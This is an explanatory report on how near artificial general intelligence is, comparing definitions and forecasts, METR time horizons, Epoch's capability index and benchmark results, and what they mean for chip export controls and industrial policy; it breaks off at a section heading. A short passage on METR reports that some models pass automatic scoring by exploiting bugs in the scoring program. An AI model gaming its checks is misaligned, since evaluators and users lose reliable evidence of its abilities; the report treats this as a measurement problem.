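# How near artificial general intelligence is, and what the answer means for trade and industrial policy

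## Deciding what "artificial general intelligence" has to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people in nearly all of it. Researchers wanted the term AGI because "artificial intelligence" was already used for chess programs and spam filters, and they needed a name for machines with broad competence. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology magazine Huxiu, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed the term for a book that he and others were planning in 2001 and 2002. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, but almost nobody had noticed. Governments now decide whether to sell advanced chips to rivals, and what to subsidise at home, partly based on when they expect AGI to arrive.

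A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It contains a vast number of adjustable numerical values, called parameters. To train it, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through it, compare its predictions with the real data, and adjust the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Each step uses ordinary multiplication and addition, but training requires so much arithmetic that a general-purpose processor would take far too long. Developers therefore buy chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and connect many thousands of these chips in data centres. Running a finished model takes similar hardware because every answer requires new calculations with the parameters, and models that deliberate before answering need many more calculations.

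This computing power is usually called compute. The economist Anton Korinek explains that firms keep buying more of it because models' predictions improve in a regular way as parameters and training data grow, and increasing either requires more compute. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the compute behind leading models had doubled about every six months over the preceding decade, while chips' efficiency had doubled only every two years. Spending almost tripled each year to make up the difference.

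An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before selling or transferring listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, tariffs, equity stakes, procurement or permits. One example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays firms to build chip plants in the United States.

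### Why "is AGI near?" has no answer yet

After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checks both statements against the public evidence. The society's reviewers note that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" the year before, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

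Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition, so more evidence about the models would not settle the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applies five families of definition, and the claim passed only under the one based on task performance. The claim failed under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, how its profile compares with human test-takers', or where it falls on DeepMind's scale of capability levels. The result was undetermined under the economic definitions because there was not enough evidence that AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight, but the variation among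 them is harder to dismiss.

The definition also affects the forecast date. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can beat people at any task without help, and 2116 for the point at which machines could take over every occupation completely. These dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

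### The definitions behind the best-known forecasts

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast dated events, hosts two questions that journalists and officials often quote. The user Anthony (2020) opened the older one, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It began under a bolder name, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and it sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. A single system must:

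- reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
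- learn the Atari game "Montezuma's Revenge" and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain its own answers, a condition meant to exclude four separate programs packaged as one. Even so, a laboratory could in principle meet the criteria by tuning one model to these four tasks, without making it very general. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is hard to verify for models that learn from much of the internet, and a later copy of the criteria omits it.

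The newer question, on the "first general AI system", sets a much harder test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, lists the full criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it. It must score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and others compiled, and must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent. Forecasters' medians for the two questions were more than five years apart in October 2025, and still about four years apart on Metaculus's list of July 2026.

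*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and proven forecasters, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. It does not need to control robots. Because the definition covers every such occupation, the date of AGI depends on the last one in which a system meets the standard, however well systems perform in the others. The median expert's date of 2050, which is conditional on AGI coming before 2100, applies only to this demanding definition.

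The forecasters at the AI Futures Project replaced "AGI" with several narrower milestones for precise purposes. Their automated coder is an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI project. More exactly, a present-day project that dismissed its human coders and gave 5% of its compute to the AI would progress as fast as one whose human coders worked without any AI. A more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A still broader milestone is an AI that could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

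The superhuman AI researcher is close to what people mean by full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. That also comes in degrees, which Cotra's scheme distinguishes most clearly. She asks how much progress would slow if all the people vanished from AI research. Today, she thinks, it would probably stop within weeks. "Adequacy" is the point at which AI could keep research moving without people, even if only with great difficulty. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people, much as a chess engine gains nothing from a human partner. She earlier defined full automation as a slowdown of less than 25% after a company dismissed its technical staff. That lies a little beyond parity, and she calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary".

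*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the field. They use the standard model of the mind from a century of research on human intelligence tests, and they divide the definition into ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how the AI debate had made little reference to that research.

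| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but the scores for three of the ten abilities did not change, and the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. The 57% score dates from August 2025 and belongs to GPT-5, which is no longer a frontier model, so it is not a guide to the best current systems. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and it means a system with no lasting memory could still score 90%. The scheme's makers designed it to measure human-level cognition, not economic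 impact, and they warn that a score does not directly predict automation.

### One imagined system, six verdicts

Suppose a laboratory released a system that writes working code from a specification better and faster than the best engineers, but cannot run a project for a year. It matches the frontier models of 2026 in conversation, general knowledge and vision. After a few weeks, though, it loses track of what it has learned, returns to approaches that have already failed, and cannot tell which goals to give up, so people have to keep redirecting it. It also has no skill with robots.

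This weakness is plausible. Huxiu mentions a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates the kind of failure in question.

| Milestone | Does the system meet it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Probably | No test involves more than 100 hours of play |
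| First general AI system (Manifold's copy) | No | The model car |
| AGI by the standard of the Forecasting Research Institute | No | Occupations that consist of long-running responsibility |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Probably | Human researchers remain to direct it |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No | Research stalls once people leave |
| 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues | No, 90% at most | Long-term memory storage |

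An honest forecaster could therefore report that the same system is or is not AGI, depending on the definition. The system also fails to meet different definitions for different reasons. It fails the harder Metaculus question because it lacks robotic skill, which is unrelated to its trouble with long projects. If its developers taught it to build model cars, it might pass, but it would still be unable to run a shop.

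The automated coder is the most borderline case. The system replaces coding staff if they only carry out what researchers ask for, but it may not if they also maintain a large body of code for years and remember why each piece is there. The definition is based on how fast the whole project goes, so the answer depends on how much of that maintenance the remaining people could take over.

If research stops without people, the system cannot reach Cotra's parity on self-improvement, however well it codes. Removing the people would eliminate all progress, and removing the AI could never eliminate more than that. The system could make its human colleagues ten times as productive and still fall short.

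### The milestone each policy question needs

An AI with superb software skills could threaten a government's computer networks without meeting any of these definitions. It is less obvious which milestone matters for most trade and industrial policy.

If the concern is that one country will gain a lasting lead, the milestone to watch is the superhuman AI researcher, or Cotra's parity. While people do the research, a laboratory that is a year behind can narrow the gap by hiring, copying and learning from what the leader has shown to be possible. Once models do the research, each better model speeds up work on the next, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Cotra expects that at parity AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers where they now have thousands. A country could reach this milestone while its AI remained poor at law or accountancy. Metaculus's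 dates are nearly useless here because neither of its questions tests research.

AI research would still need chips after it was automated. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding helps less and less as a project runs short of compute for its experiments. Cotra distinguishes AI research from AI production (the whole chain of chip plants, equipment makers and power stations) and expects machines to take over production later than research. In the interval, a country could have self-improving software and still depend on other countries' factories. Export controls and subsidies for chip plants would have most of their effect then, if they have much effect at all.

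A policy that depends on an AGI milestone must also say who will judge whether it has been reached. The Metaculus questions can accept a credible statement from the developers, who have an obvious interest in the result. The Forecasting Research Institute relies on a majority of its expert panel. Nobody can observe the automated coder or Cotra's thresholds directly, because no company will dismiss its whole staff to test them. OpenAI and Microsoft once had contract terms that depended on the arrival of AGI, but Huxiu reports that they replaced that trigger with a fixed period. A ministry drafting a licence rule might also use a fixed period.

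Questions about growth and jobs need a different milestone, and Korinek's algebra shows why. He writes the output of an industrial economy as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. Capital can multiply far more easily than labour, so labour is the bottleneck, and its scarcity keeps wages high. With AGI, and with robots that soon follow, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker does. Firms can build more M, which removes the bottleneck, so output grows faster and labour is no longer especially scarce. This result depends on the plus sign, which makes machines a perfect substitute for people. The imagined system would substitute for programmers and few others, so the rest of the workforce would still limit what the economy can produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard fits these questions best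 because it is broad and caps cost. The cap matters because a machine that does an accountant's work at fifty times an accountant's pay would not displace accountants.

But adoption, the spread of existing AI into firms and public services, has its own pace, even when a system is capable and affordable. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss his argument that the outside world sets a speed limit, because developers of self-driving cars or travel-booking agents have to try them in real conditions, wait for failures, and find customers willing to put up with them in the meantime. A finance ministry that plans for unemployment or higher tax receipts needs separate dates for when a system can do the work and when ordinary firms will have handed the work over.

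## Reading the capability measurements

Forecasters put dates on milestones like these by measuring how fast something is rising and estimating when it would reach the level they care about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, combines dozens of tests into one index. Other groups write single tests meant to be very hard and publish the percentage that each model solves.

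Most of these measurements cover work that a computer can mark automatically, such as code that has to run or mathematics with one right answer. Models almost certainly improved quickly at this kind of work through 2026. The measurements are much weaker evidence about work that needs judgement, and several no longer have tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

### How METR turns test results into hours

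A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because ordinary test scores are hard to relate to real work. Knowing that a model scored 70% on a programming test gives little idea of which jobs it could do, but a task that takes an engineer two hours is easy to picture.

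METR publishes its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains its method. It first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task after asking them to finish as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, an average that one very slow person cannot distort much. METR then gives a model with tools for running code six independent attempts at each of the same tasks.

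Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b).

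Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours. Those two values imply that b is about 1, in which case the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is inferred from the fitted curve because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. Still, a ministry that wants to know whether AI could process benefit claims unsupervised should care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

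The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

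### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
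| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

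A steady exponential trend has a constant doubling time, but METR's estimate depends on where the trend line starts. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress may have sped up, but the shortest estimate is also based on the fewest models. The January series contains only 11 models that were state of the art when they came out, and some of those date from 2023. By November 2026, the usual summary was a doubling every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

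Some of the early growth in time horizons was probably easier to achieve than it looks. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. A model that becomes good enough for 2-minute tasks is therefore nearly good enough for 30-minute ones, and its horizon can grow tenfold with little improvement in the model. The tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires much more improvement.

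This is a reason to distrust the trend between GPT-4 and the models of late 2024, but it doesn't explain what came afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the easy stretch when it reached 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. Two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, though the result is close to the four-month figure.

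### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half, so horizons of 20 and 100 hours can fit the results almost equally well.

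Small decisions by the analysts then matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the March correction changed recent models' horizons more than those of earlier ones. Choosing different tasks has a larger effect. When METR re-estimated the same models on its new task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

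The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much that uncertainty affects the results. METR averages only successful attempts. Accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

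Cheating causes the widest disagreement. Some models pass the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. The high estimate is about 25 times the low one, a gap of four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

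There are arguments for both treatments. A model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the work, and its output would be useless to an employer. But counting every such run as a failure may understate what the model could do without cheating. The wide range is more informative than any single value within it.

### How little real work looks like the tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. Most jobs are messier. An experienced employee knows a project's history and what the client really wants, most of which is unwritten. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or an outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean two days of that person's work.

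Naam argues that data from inside two AI companies contradict the METR chart, because models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The companies' measures also have problems, but they suggest that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks can be many times longer than one measured on the tasks people give models at work.

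METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks for the trend outside METR's own tasks, in areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of weeks in programming and minutes in something else. This spread matters a great deal for a definition like the Forecasting Research Institute's, which depends on when the last occupation meets the standard.

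*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, provides the newest evidence on messy work. METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgement. Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but METR's researchers were well placed to judge the evaluations because designing them is a large part of their own work.

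### Extrapolating to a working year

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The arithmetic for such an extrapolation is simple, and doing it by hand shows which assumptions matter.

For a model to complete a task that takes a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 125 from its March 2026 level of 16 hours. That is about seven doublings. At 80% success, the horizon would have to grow from 4 hours, a factor of 500, which is about nine doublings.

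| Doubling time | From 16 hours at 50% success | From 4 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Four months | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| 207 days | Early 2030 | Spring 2031 |

The slowest pace, 207 days, is close to the seven months that METR first measured. Using the 196 days from METR's January update instead would move the date from early 2030 to the end of 2029.

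Sixteen hours is a lower bound, and the uncertainty around it is wide. Even for Opus 4.5, which was well within what the tasks could measure, the top of METR's range was 2.3 times its estimate. An error of that size in the starting value would shift the projected date by only about five months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings at the four-month pace. The choice of doubling time matters more, since it moves the date by more than two years.

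A starting value as uncertain as GPT-5.6 Sol's shifts the projected date by about a year and a half. If the value doubles every four months from June 2026, a model that starts at 11 hours reaches 2,000 hours at the end of 2028, while one that starts at 270 hours gets there in the middle of 2027.

The trend may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning as fast as they have been. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Spending on it can grow quickly while it is a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can only grow as fast as the budget does. However, the doubling time could get shorter if AI starts to do more of the research. The table assumes that neither happens, or that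 the two effects cancel out.

By METR's method, timing a single 2,000-hour task would take someone a year per attempt. Splitting the year into a thousand small jobs would not help, because METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the line crossed 2,000 hours, the result would apply to software work that an outsider with clear instructions could do in full. It would be strong evidence that the AI Futures Project's automated coder was close. It would be weaker evidence about a superhuman AI researcher, who also has to choose which projects are worth a year, and very weak evidence about accountants.

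### How Epoch makes one score out of many tests

Most tests are useful for only a year or two. Early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right, and in both cases the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's solution, an index built from nearly 40 tests, or benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between them:

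expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from every available result, as its *Methodology* explains. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, because other models were run on benchmarks from both periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach and uses it to look for sudden accelerations.

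The size of a point is arbitrary, like the size of a degree of temperature. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Epoch calculates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year from then until the end of 2025. A later calculation, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth therefore had one clear acceleration, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and has been roughly steady since.

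Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, five index points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months, which is the same pace that people read off METR's chart. This agreement is reassuring but adds little new evidence, because the rule was derived from those same models and both measurements rely on work that computers can mark.

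That bias may also account for much of the acceleration. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that sped up mostly involve programming and mathematics. Laboratories deliberately targeted these areas, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check answers immediately. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools, did not accelerate in the same way, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it and might have missed a change. Even so, it would be rash to assume that skill at negotiating or managing people rose by the same 15 points.

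Equal steps on Epoch's index may not be equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the spacing of the scores comes from the statistical model. The steady rise since 2024 is therefore partly a result of how Epoch built the scale. A forecaster can reasonably use the index to check whether progress has changed speed, but no score on it corresponds to AGI.

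Putting people on the same scale as models doesn't fix this. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does so and finds that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, so a single number can't describe a test's difficulty for both. The analysis then uses four separate skills.

The index is also less precise at the top, however many tests it includes. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simple model of a hypothetical GPT-6. One set of results gives an index score of 161.6, with a margin of 0.75. If GPT-6 scores 95% on a test instead, the estimate becomes 176, with a margin of 4, which is about three months' progress. Near the ceiling, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can look like a large difference in capability.

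### How fast the hardest tests filled up

The ARC Prize foundation writes puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. When it released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025, plain language models scored 0% and models that reason before answering scored in single digits. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 77.1% on the benchmark for its Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC Prize followed with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This time the puzzles are small games without instructions, and a player must work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best frontier model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

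Both scores are for the same model on the same games, but they used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI provides these features and designed Astra to use them.

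The harness mattered more than how long the model was allowed to think. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning switched off in the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, and was cheaper to run. OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining reasoning and condensing the record affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

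OpenAI's point is fair, because a person playing one of these games does not forget her reasoning after every move, and customers use the models with these features switched on. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the plain interface as well, and that companies can only be compared under the same conditions. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what Astra can do when properly set up, but the fair measure of progress since March is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. News reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% made the jump look larger than it was, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

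ARC Prize also compared the number of moves Astra made with the number made by about 500 members of the public, whom it had tested before the launch. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded, so this result counts against a common view that models can only learn from enormous amounts of experience. But every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

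FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra solved all but one of the problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as a score of 98%. Astra later solved the last one too, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026, after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Mistakes in the answer key could have lowered some models' earlier scores. They cannot plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 98%, but they make it hard to say exactly when in those fourteen months the improvement came.

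Faulty items did more harm to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that companies long used to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly could still lose up to 16 points on them. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores.

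Even a correct pass may be of little use to the people who own the code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. The tests check whether the program works, but maintainers also need code they can maintain for years.

### Did progress stall in early 2026?

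In early 2026, some commentators said that AI progress had plateaued, and a Brookings argument about selling chips to China relies on that claim. If they were right, scores should have stayed about the same for the rest of the year.

The capability measurements do not show a slowdown. On ARC-AGI-3, with the harness held constant, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. The Epoch index reached 167 in September, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, a slightly faster rise than the trend since 2024. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR says it has seen no sign that exponential growth in time horizons is slowing, but its old tasks became unreliable just as the claim of a slowdown was spreading, so those horizons are poor evidence either way after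 March. Newer models have also kept appearing. In November, Zvi's blog post *AI #195* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index.

A defender of the claim could reply that laboratories train for exactly this sort of test, so rising scores might conceal a plateau in useful ability. That reply does not fit ARC-AGI-3 well, because the model must discover each game's rules for itself. It is more plausible for work that needs judgement, where the best evidence is METR's November result that models could not design one useful evaluation. METR added tasks of this kind only recently, and one poor result shows only that the models' level is low. METR will have to give later models the same tasks to find out whether that level is also flat.

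## Judging whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending the time-horizon trend to a working year meant assuming that research keeps its present pace. At a doubling every four months, the seven doublings take 28 months. If AI made research twice as fast as it was when METR measured that pace, they would take 14 months, and if each new model sped research up further, the later doublings would come even sooner. If AI adds little, progress depends on how many people and chips the companies can pay for. Disagreement over how much AI speeds up research accounts for much of the gap between forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher within a few years and those who expect to wait decades.

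Progress at one leading company, Anthropic, is probably about twice as fast as it was before late 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. It is much less clear whether AI's contribution alone could keep progress accelerating if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips.

### The loop and its threshold

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Better machines speed up research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and the remaining ones may get harder faster than the machines improve.

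Their starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In its simplest form, with research effort defined broadly enough to include AI, it is:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of the same ability.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the chips that both use for experiments.
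- λ sets how much faster discoveries come when effort increases. At a value of 1, twice the effort gives twice the discoveries.
- β sets how quickly further improvements get harder as A rises.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, β is well above zero, so firms have to keep adding researchers just to hold growth steady. AI differs because A can raise R. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%, and s the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Each 1% gain in A then speeds up discovery by λ × s × c per cent through the extra effort, while the growing difficulty of new ideas takes away β per cent. The growth rate of A therefore increases only if:

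(λ/β) × s × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the result self-sustaining acceleration. If the left side equals 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, research is still faster than it would be without AI, but growth slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips. A company could automate all its research and stay below the threshold because new ideas get harder to find too quickly, or cross the threshold with people still in charge.

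### Estimating where the loop stands

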